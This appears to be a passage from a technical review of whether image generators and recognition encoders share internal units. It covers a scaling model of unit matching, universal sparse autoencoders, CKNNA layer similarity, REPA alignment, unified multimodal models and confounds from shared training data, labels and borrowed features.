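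Here $N$ is the number of units and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm comes from information theory. If the feature and the interference both follow a normal distribution, reading the unit provides $\tfrac12\log(1+s)$ of information about the feature. This information has diminishing returns in $s$. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to $\log(1+s)$, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.09. The budget reflects a limit on the units' total variance, which grows in proportion to $N$. Every unit also has some irreducible noise, so making a feature stand out uses up some of that variance.

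At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This means that $w_r/(1+s_r)$ equals some constant, and solving for $s_r$ gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

Features up to the cut-off rank $r_0$ get some isolation, and all later ones stay fully mixed. Setting the sum of the scores equal to the budget gives $r_0$. The sum grows like $r_0^{\beta}$, so $r_0$ grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. If a match requires a score of at least $\tau$, the last feature to qualify has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$. The number of matches is therefore also proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$, a power law with an exponent below 1. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

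For example, let $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, and require $s\ge 3$, which means a correlation of at least 0.75. In a network with 10,000 units, the cut-off is at about rank 79, and 39 features qualify. In a network with a million units, a hundred times as many, the cut-off is at about rank 780, and 390 features qualify, which is ten times as many matches.

The same example shows the polarization. The tenth feature's isolation score rises from about 60 in the small network to 6,100 in the large one, while feature 100 goes from no isolation to about 60. On average, the matched features become ten times cleaner. The isolation left over for the unmatched units falls to about a tenth per unit, because there are so many more of them.

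### What the model takes for granted

Dravid and colleagues checked the mathematics on simulated networks with about 1,000 to 131,000 units. The matching procedure recovered the predicted exponent for six values of $\beta$, along with the polarization. This shows that mutual best partners are a reasonable stand-in for features above a threshold. But the researchers built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated units, so the simulation can't show that training leads real networks to allocate their units this way.

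No one has measured $\beta$ separately for images. With a suitable $\beta$, the model can produce any exponent between 0 and 1, so the observed exponent is a weak test of the model. Polarization is a better test because the model predicts it for every $\beta$ above 1.

The budget is also rather strange because it limits the total variance but not the variance of any one unit. With $\beta=2$, a single unit would need about 60% of the budget to represent the most important feature, however large the network is. If each unit had its own fixed limit instead, the isolation scores would have a ceiling. The same optimisation would then make the number of matches grow in proportion to $N$, and the matched units wouldn't become cleaner with size. The measurements disagree with both predictions, which favours the original version. But it's hard to believe that a real network has one unit that dominant,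 so the model may give the right trends for the wrong reason.

For comparing generators and encoders, the model's most important assumption is that the same features have nearly the same order of importance in both networks. Dravid and colleagues justify this by noting that the networks learn from similar data. But a feature's importance depends on the loss, which differs between the two. The texture of a wall may be very important for a generator's loss and hardly affect the loss of an encoder trained on captions. The model explains how many units two networks will share if the order is the same, but not why it would be the same.

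The exponent doesn't help to test this assumption either, because identical and unrelated rankings can both produce the same value. If the rankings are identical, an exponent of 0.6 requires $\beta\approx 1.67$. If the two networks rank the same features in unrelated orders, and the number of features grows in proportion to $N$, each network isolates a number of features proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. The two selections then overlap only by chance, in a number proportional to $N^{2/\beta-1}$, which is again $N^{0.6}$ when $\beta=1.25$.

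Matches between language models, which all learn to predict text, have exponents in the same range of 0.5 to 0.7. For the reason just given, this similarity doesn't show that a difference in objectives matters little. Comparing the number of matches at a given size would be more informative than comparing exponents. If generating and recognising images require different features, a generator and an encoder should share fewer units than two encoders do. Dravid and colleagues counted matches of both kinds at the smallest size, between pMF and OpenCLIP and between OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but used the counts for separate checks and didn't compare them.

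## Comparing directions and whole layers

Matching units one by one misses a feature that one network keeps in a single unit and another spreads over several. Suppose network A has four units, each responding to one of four uncorrelated features, $z_1$ to $z_4$, of equal variance. Network B represents the same features, but each of its four units mixes all of them:

$$v_1=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4),\qquad v_2=\tfrac12(z_1-z_2+z_3-z_4)$$
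$$v_3=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2-z_3-z_4),\qquad v_4=\tfrac12(z_1-z_2-z_3+z_4)$$

Every unit in A correlates with every unit in B at 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair stands out. But half the sum of B's units equals $z_1$, and similar sums give the other three features. A weighted sum like this corresponds to a direction in the layer. The next layer can use this direction as easily as a single unit, because that layer computes weighted sums of units.

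Researchers can look for shared directions with sparse autoencoders. They can also compare whole layers by checking whether two layers group the same images together.

### One dictionary for several encoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes a strength for each direction in the dictionary. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each of several networks its own encoder and dictionary but used one common list of strengths for all of them. If $A^{(i)}$ is the output of network $i$ for a batch of image patches, then

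$$Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=Z\,D^{(j)}$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each training step picks one network at random, computes $Z$ from that network alone, and reconstructs the activations of every network from it. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors. If entry 500 of $Z$ stood for dog faces in one network and for bolts in another, the reconstructions would be poor, so training pushes each entry to stand for the same thing everywhere.

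Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary with 6,144 entries on the last layers of three networks: a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which learns from captions much as CLIP does. None of the three generates images, so the results concern what differently trained recognition networks share and extend to generators only by analogy.

For every pair of networks, the activations of one predicted those of the other better than guessing the average would. Predictions within a network were better than predictions between networks, as expected. Many of the important entries are easy to recognise, including the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group.

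To find out which entries the networks share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each entry was active in each network. If $p_i$ is network $i$'s share of these occasions, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

The score is 1 if the entry is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. An entry split evenly between two networks scores $\log 2/\log 3\approx 0.63$. More than 1,000 entries scored close to 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, so its entries are active mostly in two of the three networks. Very few entries scored below 0.2.

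Equal frequency is a weak standard, though, because an entry could be active equally often in each network but on different patches. A stricter measure counts only the patches where an entry is active in all three networks. Roughly the hundred most important entries met this standard 50–80% of the time. The overall figures were 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the label-trained transformer and 34% for SigLIP, so most activity was not shared by all three networks.

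Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most important entries are the most widely shared. The correlation between an entry's importance and the number of patches where all three networks activate it is 0.63, rising to 0.89 among entries with more than 1,000 such patches. Some of this correlation probably results from how the two quantities are measured. An entry that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three networks, and it also contributes more to the average activation used to compute its importance.

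The entries that only DINOv2 uses respond to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, the top faces of boxes, and the rims of domes. This fits DINOv2's training on different crops of the same scene. SigLIP has its own entries that combine pictures and writing, such as one that is active on both star shapes and the printed word "star". These differences suggest that the training task affects which features a network learns, even among discriminative networks.

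The shared dictionary also differs from what separate autoencoders find. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one autoencoder on each network and looked for directions that matched those in the shared dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found a match for 38% of the entries in the label-trained transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with none for random directions. They conclude that joint training can reveal features that separate training misses. Joint training might also distort features to fit all three networks, and the overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations.

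### The missing generator

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) describes a newer method that separates shared directions from private ones. It uses a single encoder for all the networks, a common dictionary, and a private dictionary for each network. A learned gate between 0 and 1 divides each strength between the common and private dictionaries. For the same three kinds of network, the two dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance, and the common dictionary alone explained 54%.

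The private features look almost negligible by this count, but the loss includes a separate term that favors reconstructing everything from the common dictionary alone. Changing the weight on that term would probably change the division between common and private features. Zhu and Luo also tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional recognition network, but again did not test a generator.

Lei and Yao fitted a common dictionary to only one generator, SDXL. Even for this one model, they had to add an adapter for each block and corrections for the time step, because a concept's representation changes between blocks and over time. As generation proceeds, concepts move from the earliest block towards intermediate and later ones.

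None of these studies fits a common dictionary to both a generator and an encoder, and no other study seems to have done so yet. It should be possible, since a diffusion model can process an ordinary photograph with added noise. A researcher could train a universal autoencoder on the diffusion model and DINOv2 together and look for dictionary entries that only one of them uses.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

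Most existing comparisons between generators and encoders are of whole layers. If two layers represent similar things, photographs that are close together in one should be close together in the other. This comparison works even when the layers have different numbers of units, and it doesn't require matching individual units or directions.

Take four photographs, and find the nearest neighbour of each in an encoder and in a generator:

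| Photograph | Nearest in the encoder | Nearest in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | Chapel | Chapel |
| Chapel | Cathedral | Cathedral |
| Kitchen | Bathroom | Chapel |
| Bathroom | Kitchen | Kitchen |

The neighbours are the same for three of the four photographs, so the overlap is 0.75. Random neighbours would give 0.33 on average.

CKNNA, short for centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, refines this count by giving more weight to neighbours that are very similar. Let $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ be the vectors for photograph $i$ in the two networks. Let $\tilde K_{ij}$ be the inner product of $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$, minus the average inner product of $\phi_i$ with all the photographs, and define $\tilde L_{ij}$ in the same way from $\psi$. Then

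$$\mathrm{Align}(\phi,\psi)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}$$

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\mathrm{Align}(\phi,\psi)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(\phi,\phi)\,\mathrm{Align}(\psi,\psi)}}$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if photograph $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of photograph $i$ in both networks, and 0 otherwise. If all the nearest neighbours in the example are equally similar, the numerator is proportional to 3 and the denominator to $\sqrt{4\times4}=4$, so CKNNA is also 0.75. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 for every pair gives CKA, an older measure that compares all the similarities instead of only those between neighbours.

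A CKNNA score means little without the number of photographs and the value of $k$. If someone adds a thousand photographs of cathedrals to the collection, both networks will probably still place the first cathedral next to another cathedral, but they may not pick the same one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for the plain overlap in *From Plato to Aristotle*. With $k$ fixed, a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so the overlap can fall even though neither network has changed. They also point out that overlap is a lenient standard. Stretching all the distances in a network without changing their order leaves every photograph with the same neighbours, but may lower CKA.

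### High similarity without shared units, and the reverse

Networks A and B from the start of this section would have a CKNNA of 1, because B's units are a rotation of A's and rotation preserves inner products. But no unit in A has a correlation above 0.5 with any unit in B. High whole-layer similarity therefore doesn't show that two networks share even a single unit, or which features they have in common.

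Shared units don't guarantee similar layers either. Suppose two layers have 100 units each, all with the same variance. Ten units are identical in both layers, and the other 90 in each are unrelated to everything else. Unit matching would reveal the ten identical pairs. But comparing whole layers would show almost nothing in common, because the shared units contribute only a tenth of the variation in how similar two photographs are within each layer. The similarities in one layer would therefore correlate with those in the other at only 0.1.

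### How similar diffusion models are to DINOv2

In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a diffusion model's layers match an encoder's when the model hasn't been trained to match them. They used SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 7 million steps with only the usual velocity loss. SiT-XL takes noisy images as input, in compressed form, so they ran it on noisy photographs and compared its layers with DINOv2's on clean ones. They used 10,000 photographs and $k=10$, so a random neighbour would match about once in a thousand.

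SiT and DINOv2 were weakly similar. SiT was closer to DINOv2 than the masked autoencoder was, but further from it than MoCov3, another encoder trained without labels. This fits poorly with the usual division of models, which groups the masked autoencoder with DINOv2 rather than with the diffusion model. Diffusion models were closer to DINOv2 when they were larger or trained for longer, but even after 7 million steps, SiT was less similar to DINOv2 than MoCov3 was. A second diffusion transformer, DiT, gave similar results.

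Yu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to recognise ImageNet classes. Accuracy peaked at layer 20 of 28, where it was still well below DINOv2's, and then fell quickly. They suggest that the last layers have to discard some information about the image's content to produce fine detail. The object units in the dissected GANs were also mostly in the middle layers.

Yu and colleagues found that whole-layer similarity rises with model size, while Dravid and colleagues found that the share of units with a match falls. These results are compatible, because superposition can prevent unit matching from detecting shared features. But the studies used different generators, and Yu and colleagues gave theirs noisy photographs, while Dravid and colleagues had theirs produce images from pure noise. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same set of models.

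### Training a generator to match an encoder

Yu and colleagues then added a second loss to push the generator's features towards the encoder's. They call the method REPA, for representation alignment. At each training step, DINOv2 processes the clean photograph and produces a vector $y_n$ for each of $N$ patches. The diffusion model processes the noisy version and produces a vector $h_n$ for the same patch in one of its early layers. A small extra network $g$ translates $h_n$ into DINOv2's space, and the total loss becomes

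$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{velocity}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(y_n,g(h_n)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. After training, $g$ and DINOv2 are no longer needed. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

| Generator | Training steps | Without REPA | With REPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B, 130 million parameters | 400,000 | 33.0 | 24.4 |
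| SiT-L, 458 million | 400,000 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| SiT-XL, 675 million | 400,000 | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| SiT-XL, 675 million | 4 million | – | 5.9 |
| SiT-XL, 675 million | 7 million | 8.3 | – |

SiT-XL did better after 400,000 training steps with REPA than after 7 million without it. The gain increased with the size of the generator, from 26% for the smallest to 54% for the largest. The distance used to measure this gain is computed from features of a recognition network, so it may favour this kind of training somewhat more than a human viewer would.

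These results show that an encoder's features are useful for generating images, but not that generators learn the same features on their own. If SiT had already learned everything useful in DINOv2, the extra loss would have made little difference.

The encoder's features are also more useful in some layers than in others. When Yu and colleagues applied the loss at layer 8 of SiT-L, the distance was 10.0, and a linear probe on that layer's features reached 68.1%. At layer 16, the probe reached 71.1%, but the distance rose to 12.1. Aligning more of the network with the encoder improved recognition but made the images worse, presumably because fewer layers were left to produce the details.

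The benefit also seems to be temporary. Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras (2025), in *Align & Invert*, describe a later finding that REPA helps early in training but less over time, and can eventually do harm. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on a video generator, describes switching REPA off partway through training for this reason. It argues that a generator can outgrow a frozen encoder, after which imitating the encoder holds it back. Yu and colleagues' largest model was still improving at 4 million steps, but it might have improved more without the extra loss in the later stages.

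Sfountouris and colleagues also froze a generator that had never trained with REPA and trained only the translating network $g$ to predict DINOv2's features from the generator's. Using these predictions to guide the generator in repairing blurred or incomplete images improved the results much as it did for generators trained with REPA. A generator trained without REPA must therefore contain much of the information in DINOv2's features. But $g$ has several layers and can compute new combinations of the generator's features, so the information need not be present as a unit, or even as a direction.

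### Where things are or what they are

Yu and colleagues attributed the gains to the semantic information in the encoder's features. In their experiments, encoders that were better at recognising objects generally made better teachers. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 27 encoders in *What Matters for Representation Alignment* and found that the correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the resulting generator was only 0.26 in absolute value. The spatial structure of the encoder's features predicted quality much better.

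By spatial structure, they mean that nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones. If $x_t$ is the feature vector of patch $t$, their simplest measure is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{near}}\big[\cos(x_t,x_{t'})\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{far}}\big[\cos(x_t,x_{t'})\big]$$

where two patches are near if they are less than half the image's height apart. This correlates with generation quality at 0.85, and three related measures do about as well.

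Some encoders were better teachers than PE-Core-G despite classifying images less accurately. PE-Core-G, which has 1.88 billion parameters, classifies 82.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly from its patch features. A smaller relative with 80 million parameters, adapted for spatial tasks, classifies only 53.1% correctly, but it led to a Fréchet distance of about 21, compared with 32.3 for PE-Core-G (lower is better). SAM2-S, which is built for outlining objects, was also a better teacher than PE-Core-G, although its accuracy was only about 24%.

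Correlations over 27 encoders could have many causes, so Singh and colleagues also changed the features of a single encoder. They took DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image and added a multiple of it to every patch. ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the generator got worse, with the distance rising from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch preserves the differences between patches, and therefore the spatial information. But it also makes the patches point in more similar directions, and the REPA loss with cosine similarity compares directions.

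Their improved version, iREPA, does roughly the opposite. It subtracts part of the average over patches from the encoder's features and replaces the translating network with a convolution that keeps neighbouring patches together. Generators learned faster with iREPA across a range of encoders and model sizes.

Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges and gradients, gave some improvement when used as teachers. Neither represents objects such as trees or doors, so REPA's success is poor evidence that generators need the same object features as encoders. Much of what the encoder supplies seems to be information about which patches belong together, and a generator could use that information without representing what the object is.

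CKNNA can also miss a loss of spatial information. It uses one vector per photograph and compares photographs with one another, so two networks could score highly even if one of them no longer encodes where things are. Unit matching is more sensitive to this loss because it correlates activation maps position by position.

### Models trained to do both jobs

Researchers could also train a single network to both recognise and generate images, and see whether it uses the same parts for each task. Several companies now build such unified models, which answer questions about images and generate them. Most contain a language model that reads the input and a partly separate component that produces the image.

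In *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) removed parts of three unified models, BAGEL, Ming-Omni and Qwen-Image, to look for separate parts for generating images and answering questions. With half the layers removed from the component that reads the input, BAGEL and Qwen-Image could still generate images that fitted the prompt. Performance on answering questions fell much more. Removing half of BAGEL's MLP layers lowered its score on a test of visual perception from 1,685 to 305.

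They also ranked the individual MLP units in this component. A unit's importance was its average activity multiplied by the size of the weights through which it affects the rest of the network. They then compared the most important half of the units for answering questions with the most important half for generating images, and found relatively little overlap. (Two unrelated halves would have a quarter of all the units in common.)

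The low overlap could come from the difference between text and images, rather than from recognition and generation using different units. When the model generates an image, this component mainly processes a text prompt, and when the model answers a question, the component also processes a photograph. A separate component draws the image in all three models, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether drawing a tree and recognising one involve the same unit.

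The drawing component was much more fragile. Image quality fell sharply when He, Deng and colleagues removed even a moderate share of its units. Most units were important for some prompts and denoising steps but not others, so no fixed set was safe to remove. When the researchers had BAGEL select units for each input instead, it performed about as well as before with only half of them active.

Training a model for both generation and understanding doesn't automatically improve either. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compares unified models with the recognition models they are based on, and finds that adding generation makes understanding worse on most tasks. One might expect a model that used the same features for both jobs to gain from the extra training.

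Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) built the models in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* without a pretrained image encoder, so anything that understanding and generation share must come from joint training or from the language model they started with. They tried three ways of dividing the weights and, for two of these, also trained separate models for each task as a comparison.

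| Weights | Trained on | Documents and charts | Visual and spatial detail | Following prompts | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | One job | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All shared | Both jobs | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Separate for all images | One job | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Separate for all images | Both jobs | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
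| Separate only for images being generated | Both jobs | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

The two middle columns measure understanding, and the last two measure generation. When text and images use the same weights, joint training helps understanding slightly and harms generation. When all images have their own weights, generation improves and understanding gets worse. Only the last design does well at both, although part of its success may come from an additional training task, reconstructing partly hidden images.

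Joint training improved the features even where it did not improve performance. In the model with fully shared weights, it made object classes, outlines and depth easier to read from the image features with simple probes, especially in the early and middle layers. In the design with separate image weights, it brought the features of generated images closer to those of the matching captions, as measured by CKA. Wu and colleagues conclude that each task provides useful training for the other, but that one dominates when both have to use the same computation.

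*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that sharing the attention and normalisation layers helps both tasks, while separate feed-forward (MLP) layers reduce the competition between them. The units are therefore in the part of the network that works better when kept separate. The two sets of MLP layers might still learn many of the same units, which one could check by matching units across the two sets within a single unified model.

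*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) also provides some causal evidence for a shared representation. It introduces a new concept into a unified model at one depth after another. If the concept enters early enough in a part of the network used for both recognition and generation, the model can both recognise and draw it. In four architectures, this worked only at depths where the two tasks already represented concepts in a common format. Unlike the correlations, this shows that a single change can affect both tasks, although the change is to a representation rather than to one unit.

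Other work has found useful information on the generation side that the understanding side lacks. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features changed between the images in 2,084 pairs, each differing in one small respect, such as an object's colour or position. They subtracted the response to a meaningless change of the same size in the same place, so that they weren't just measuring sensitivity to pixels. The generation-side features were more sensitive in all six models and for all four kinds of change, and they detected many changes that the understanding-side features missed. Shuffling small blocks of the images reduced this advantage in every case, so the advantage depends on spatial layout, much as the benefit of REPA does.

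Ru and colleagues then gave the understanding side access to these features. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points higher than in models trained on the same data without this access. The two sides therefore hold partly different information, at least for fine detail. However, many unified models read images through two encoders, one trained on captions for understanding and one trained to compress images for generation. In those models, some of the difference may predate joint training.

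## What the compared models share in data, labels and training losses

Unified models share parts by design. When different teams train a generator and an encoder separately, they may still use the same photographs or labels, and many generators learn with the help of a pretrained recognition network. Any of these links could produce matching units, even if generating and recognising images would otherwise lead to different features.

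### The discriminator as a recognition network

Even the plainest GAN has such a connection. Its generator never receives a photograph and learns only through the discriminator. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $x=G_\theta(z)$ for an image, the gradient that trains the generator is

$$\nabla_\theta\log(1-D(x))=-\frac{1}{1-D(x)}\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right)^{T}\nabla_x D(x)$$

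The last factor, $\nabla_x D(x)$, is the change in the discriminator's score for a small change in each pixel. If small changes to the windows of a generated church leave the score the same, this factor is zero for the window pixels, and the generator gets no training signal to improve them. A GAN generator can therefore learn only about differences that a recognition network detects, so it is an exaggeration to say that its objective is the opposite of a classifier's.

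Bau and colleagues dissected generators rather than discriminators because a generator must represent everything it needs to imitate the photographs, while a discriminator only has to capture the difference between real and generated images. But their own results suggest that the discriminator affects which units the generator learns. The 40% rise in the variety of matched concepts in *GAN Dissection* came from giving the discriminator extra information, with no change to the generator's design. A further change, normalising the values at each pixel, increased the number of units that matched semantic classes by 19%. (The images also became more realistic, so the extra units may simply reflect better training.)

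The discriminator in a Progressive GAN is trained from scratch alongside the generator, without labels for which pixels are trees. It affects the generator only through the finished image. The gradient at the pixels indicates how the image should change, but not how the generator should divide the work among its units. The discriminator could therefore explain why a generator represents trees at all, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the generator has a separate unit for them. The same is true of any other loss that a recognition network computes on the finished image.

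### StyleGAN-XL and its classifiers

Some generators learn from networks that already know about trees. StyleGAN models worked well on faces but poorly on ImageNet, until Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, brought pretrained classifiers into the training. Real and generated images first pass through two frozen networks, the convolutional EfficientNet and the vision transformer DeiT. Eight small discriminators then try to separate real from generated images using only the resulting features. If $P_l(x)$ stands for the features that discriminator $D_l$ receives, the game becomes

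$$\min_G\max_{\{D_l\}}\sum_l\Big(\mathbb E_x[\log D_l(P_l(x))]+\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D_l(P_l(G(z))))]\Big)$$

The generator also receives a vector for the class it should generate. This vector starts as the average of EfficientNet's features over the photographs in that class. Finally, a smaller DeiT classifies each generated image, and the generator's loss includes a penalty when the predicted class differs from the intended one. Sauer and colleagues call this classifier guidance.

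Each version adds one change to the version before it, and the versions were all trained for the same length of time. The Inception Score in the last column is high when a classifier is confident about each image's class and the images cover many classes.

| Change, added to all the previous ones | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (StyleGAN3) | 53.57 | 15.30 |
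| Discriminators on EfficientNet features, smaller noise vector | 22.98 | 57.62 |
| Class vectors from EfficientNet | 20.91 | 35.79 |
| Growing the resolution in stages | 19.51 | 35.74 |
| DeiT as a second feature network | 12.43 | 56.72 |
| Classifier guidance | 12.24 | 86.21 |

The biggest drop in the Fréchet distance comes from a step that combines two changes, so EfficientNet's features may not account for the whole drop. Guidance raises the Inception Score by half but hardly changes the Fréchet distance. This is unsurprising because guidance trains the generator to make a classifier confident, and the Inception Score measures a classifier's confidence.

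Sauer and colleagues knew that StyleGAN-XL might be fitting the measures, since the model and the measures both use a classifier. They therefore also computed the Fréchet distance with features from an untrained network. At a resolution of 256×256, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.06 and BigGAN 75.24 (lower is better), so StyleGAN-XL's images probably are better.

StyleGAN-XL's training is a serious problem for interpreting shared units. It relied on EfficientNet and DeiT, which were trained on ImageNet's labels, as ResNet50 was. When a unit in StyleGAN-XL matches one in ResNet50, both networks may represent the feature because those labels made it useful. *Rosetta Neurons* used StyleGAN-XL in its main numerical test, the inversion of 5,000 photographs.

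The method mixes the channels with fixed random filters before passing the features to the discriminators, so no discriminator receives the output of a single EfficientNet or DeiT unit. This makes direct copying of units less likely.

### Borrowed features in the one-step generators

The 2026 scaling study by Dravid and colleagues uses no GANs, but its pMF generators learn from scratch with a perceptual loss based on features from two convolutional recognition networks, the VGG classifier and ConvNeXt-V2. These models provide the first three points of each curve. According to *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, the smallest had a Fréchet distance of 9.56 with squared error alone, 5.62 with the VGG loss added, and 3.53 with ConvNeXt-V2 added as well.

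The perceptual loss applies only when the noise level $t$ is at most 0.8, or 0.6 in the longer training runs, because predictions from noisier inputs are too blurry. One-step generation starts at $t=1$, so the loss never acts directly on the computation that Dravid and colleagues recorded, although it does change the weights used in it.

It's also not obvious how VGG and ConvNeXt-V2 could explain why the number of matches grows. The pMF models get larger along the curve while the perceptual loss stays the same, so the larger generators would have to learn more from the same two networks. That is possible, but it would need separate evidence.

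The next generator, listed as Sana, comes from *SANA-Sprint* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which trained a student of a 20-step text-to-image model to produce images in one to four steps. Part of the student's loss is a GAN loss, in which small discriminators use features from the frozen teacher. These features therefore come from another generator rather than a recognition network. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) introduced this technique to replace a method that built the discriminator on DINOv2. The older method produced SDXL Turbo, the model in which Surkov and colleagues compared single neurons with sparse-autoencoder features. The best evidence that single units have causal effects in a diffusion model therefore comes from a model trained partly through the DINOv2 encoder.

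SANA-Sprint may also have recognition features. It generates a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder then expands into pixels. *Back to Basics* (2025) points out that such autoencoders are typically trained with adversarial and perceptual losses, so generation does not rely purely on diffusion.

Flux.2 Klein, the largest generator in the study, also works with compressed images. Black Forest Labs' model card, *flux.2-klein-4b*, describes it as a distilled model. The company's *Representation Comparison* explains that a good compressed format must allow accurate reconstruction, save space and be easy for a generator to learn, and that these aims conflict. Semantic structure makes the format easier to learn but may sacrifice fine detail. A reader's notes on this analysis, by chrisg777 in *FLUX.2*, attribute the semantic structure to regularisation with recognition models such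 as DINOv2. If that is right, and Klein uses the same autoencoder, recognition models have influenced the format in which Klein learns to generate images.

The pMF models were certainly trained with recognition features, and the two larger generators probably were too. No point in the scaling law for vision models is clearly free of these features.

### The same photographs, labels and architectures

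BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and pMF all learned from ImageNet, as did four of the five recognition networks in *Rosetta Neurons*. DINOv2's training set also included ImageNet photographs. OpenCLIP and Pixio learned from much larger collections of web images, which may contain some of the same photographs.

Two image collections with no photographs in common can still be alike because people took all the pictures. People tend to put the subject near the middle, hold the camera upright and photograph things they find interesting. Some of the matched units for the tench respond to the angler's head and hand because anglers like to be photographed with their catch. A network trained on footage from an underwater camera might represent the fish, but representing the hand would be of little use. Shared units are therefore evidence about the photographs people take, a narrower subject than the visual world.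 Training a generator and an encoder on frames from cameras that nobody aims would help separate the effects of photographers' habits from those of the visual world itself.

Labels are another shared cause of matching units. BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and pMF receive the class of the image to generate, and SANA-Sprint and Flux.2 Klein receive text, much as OpenCLIP learns from captions. In the scaling study, the test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so a generator unit that only encoded the label "espresso" could correlate with an encoder's espresso unit. But the label doesn't specify where the cup appears, so a unit that is active exactly on the cup in image after image must reflect something the generator computed itself.

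Shared architecture is a weaker explanation for the matches, at least on its own. The networks in the scaling study are all transformers, and some pairs use the same patch size, but untrained networks with these architectures had few matches. In the 2023 study, every shared concept had units in convolutional GANs as well as in two vision transformers.

The table lists the main pairs. "Borrowed features" come from a pretrained recognition network, so features from a GAN's own discriminator are not included.

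| Generator | Recognition network | Same training images | Labels in the generator | Labels in the recognition network | Borrowed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN (LSUN scenes) | VGG-16 scene classifier | no | no | scene labels | none |
| StyleGAN2 (LSUN cats or horses) | DINO, MAE | no | no | no | none |
| StyleGAN2 (LSUN cats or horses) | ResNet50, CLIP | no | no | class labels, captions | none |
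| BigGAN (ImageNet) | DINO, MAE | yes | class labels | no | none |
| BigGAN (ImageNet) | ResNet50 | yes | class labels | class labels | none |
| StyleGAN-XL (ImageNet) | ResNet50 | yes | class labels | class labels | EfficientNet, DeiT |
| pMF (ImageNet) | DINOv2 | partly | class labels | no | VGG, ConvNeXt-V2 |
| pMF (ImageNet) | Pixio | perhaps some | class labels | no | VGG, ConvNeXt-V2 |
| pMF (ImageNet) | OpenCLIP | perhaps some | class labels | captions | VGG, ConvNeXt-V2 |
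| SANA-Sprint | OpenCLIP, Pixio | perhaps some | text | captions (OpenCLIP only) | probably, in the autoencoder |
| Flux.2 Klein | EVA-02, Pixio | perhaps some | text | captions (EVA-02 only) | reportedly DINOv2, in the autoencoder |

### If only the cleanest pairs count

The pairs that share the least in training are StyleGAN2 with DINO and StyleGAN2 with the masked autoencoder MAE. In both pairs, the models train without labels or a pretrained network, and on different photo collections. StyleGAN2 has less in common with DINO than with MAE, because MAE also learns by producing pixels. Progressive GANs also train without labels or a pretrained network, but researchers have compared them with a scene classifier trained on labels, and only by the names of the units.

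(Even LSUN isn't quite free of recognition networks. Its creators used one, with people checking, to sort the photographs into categories. That can explain why every training picture contains a cat, but hardly why a unit picks out the ears.)

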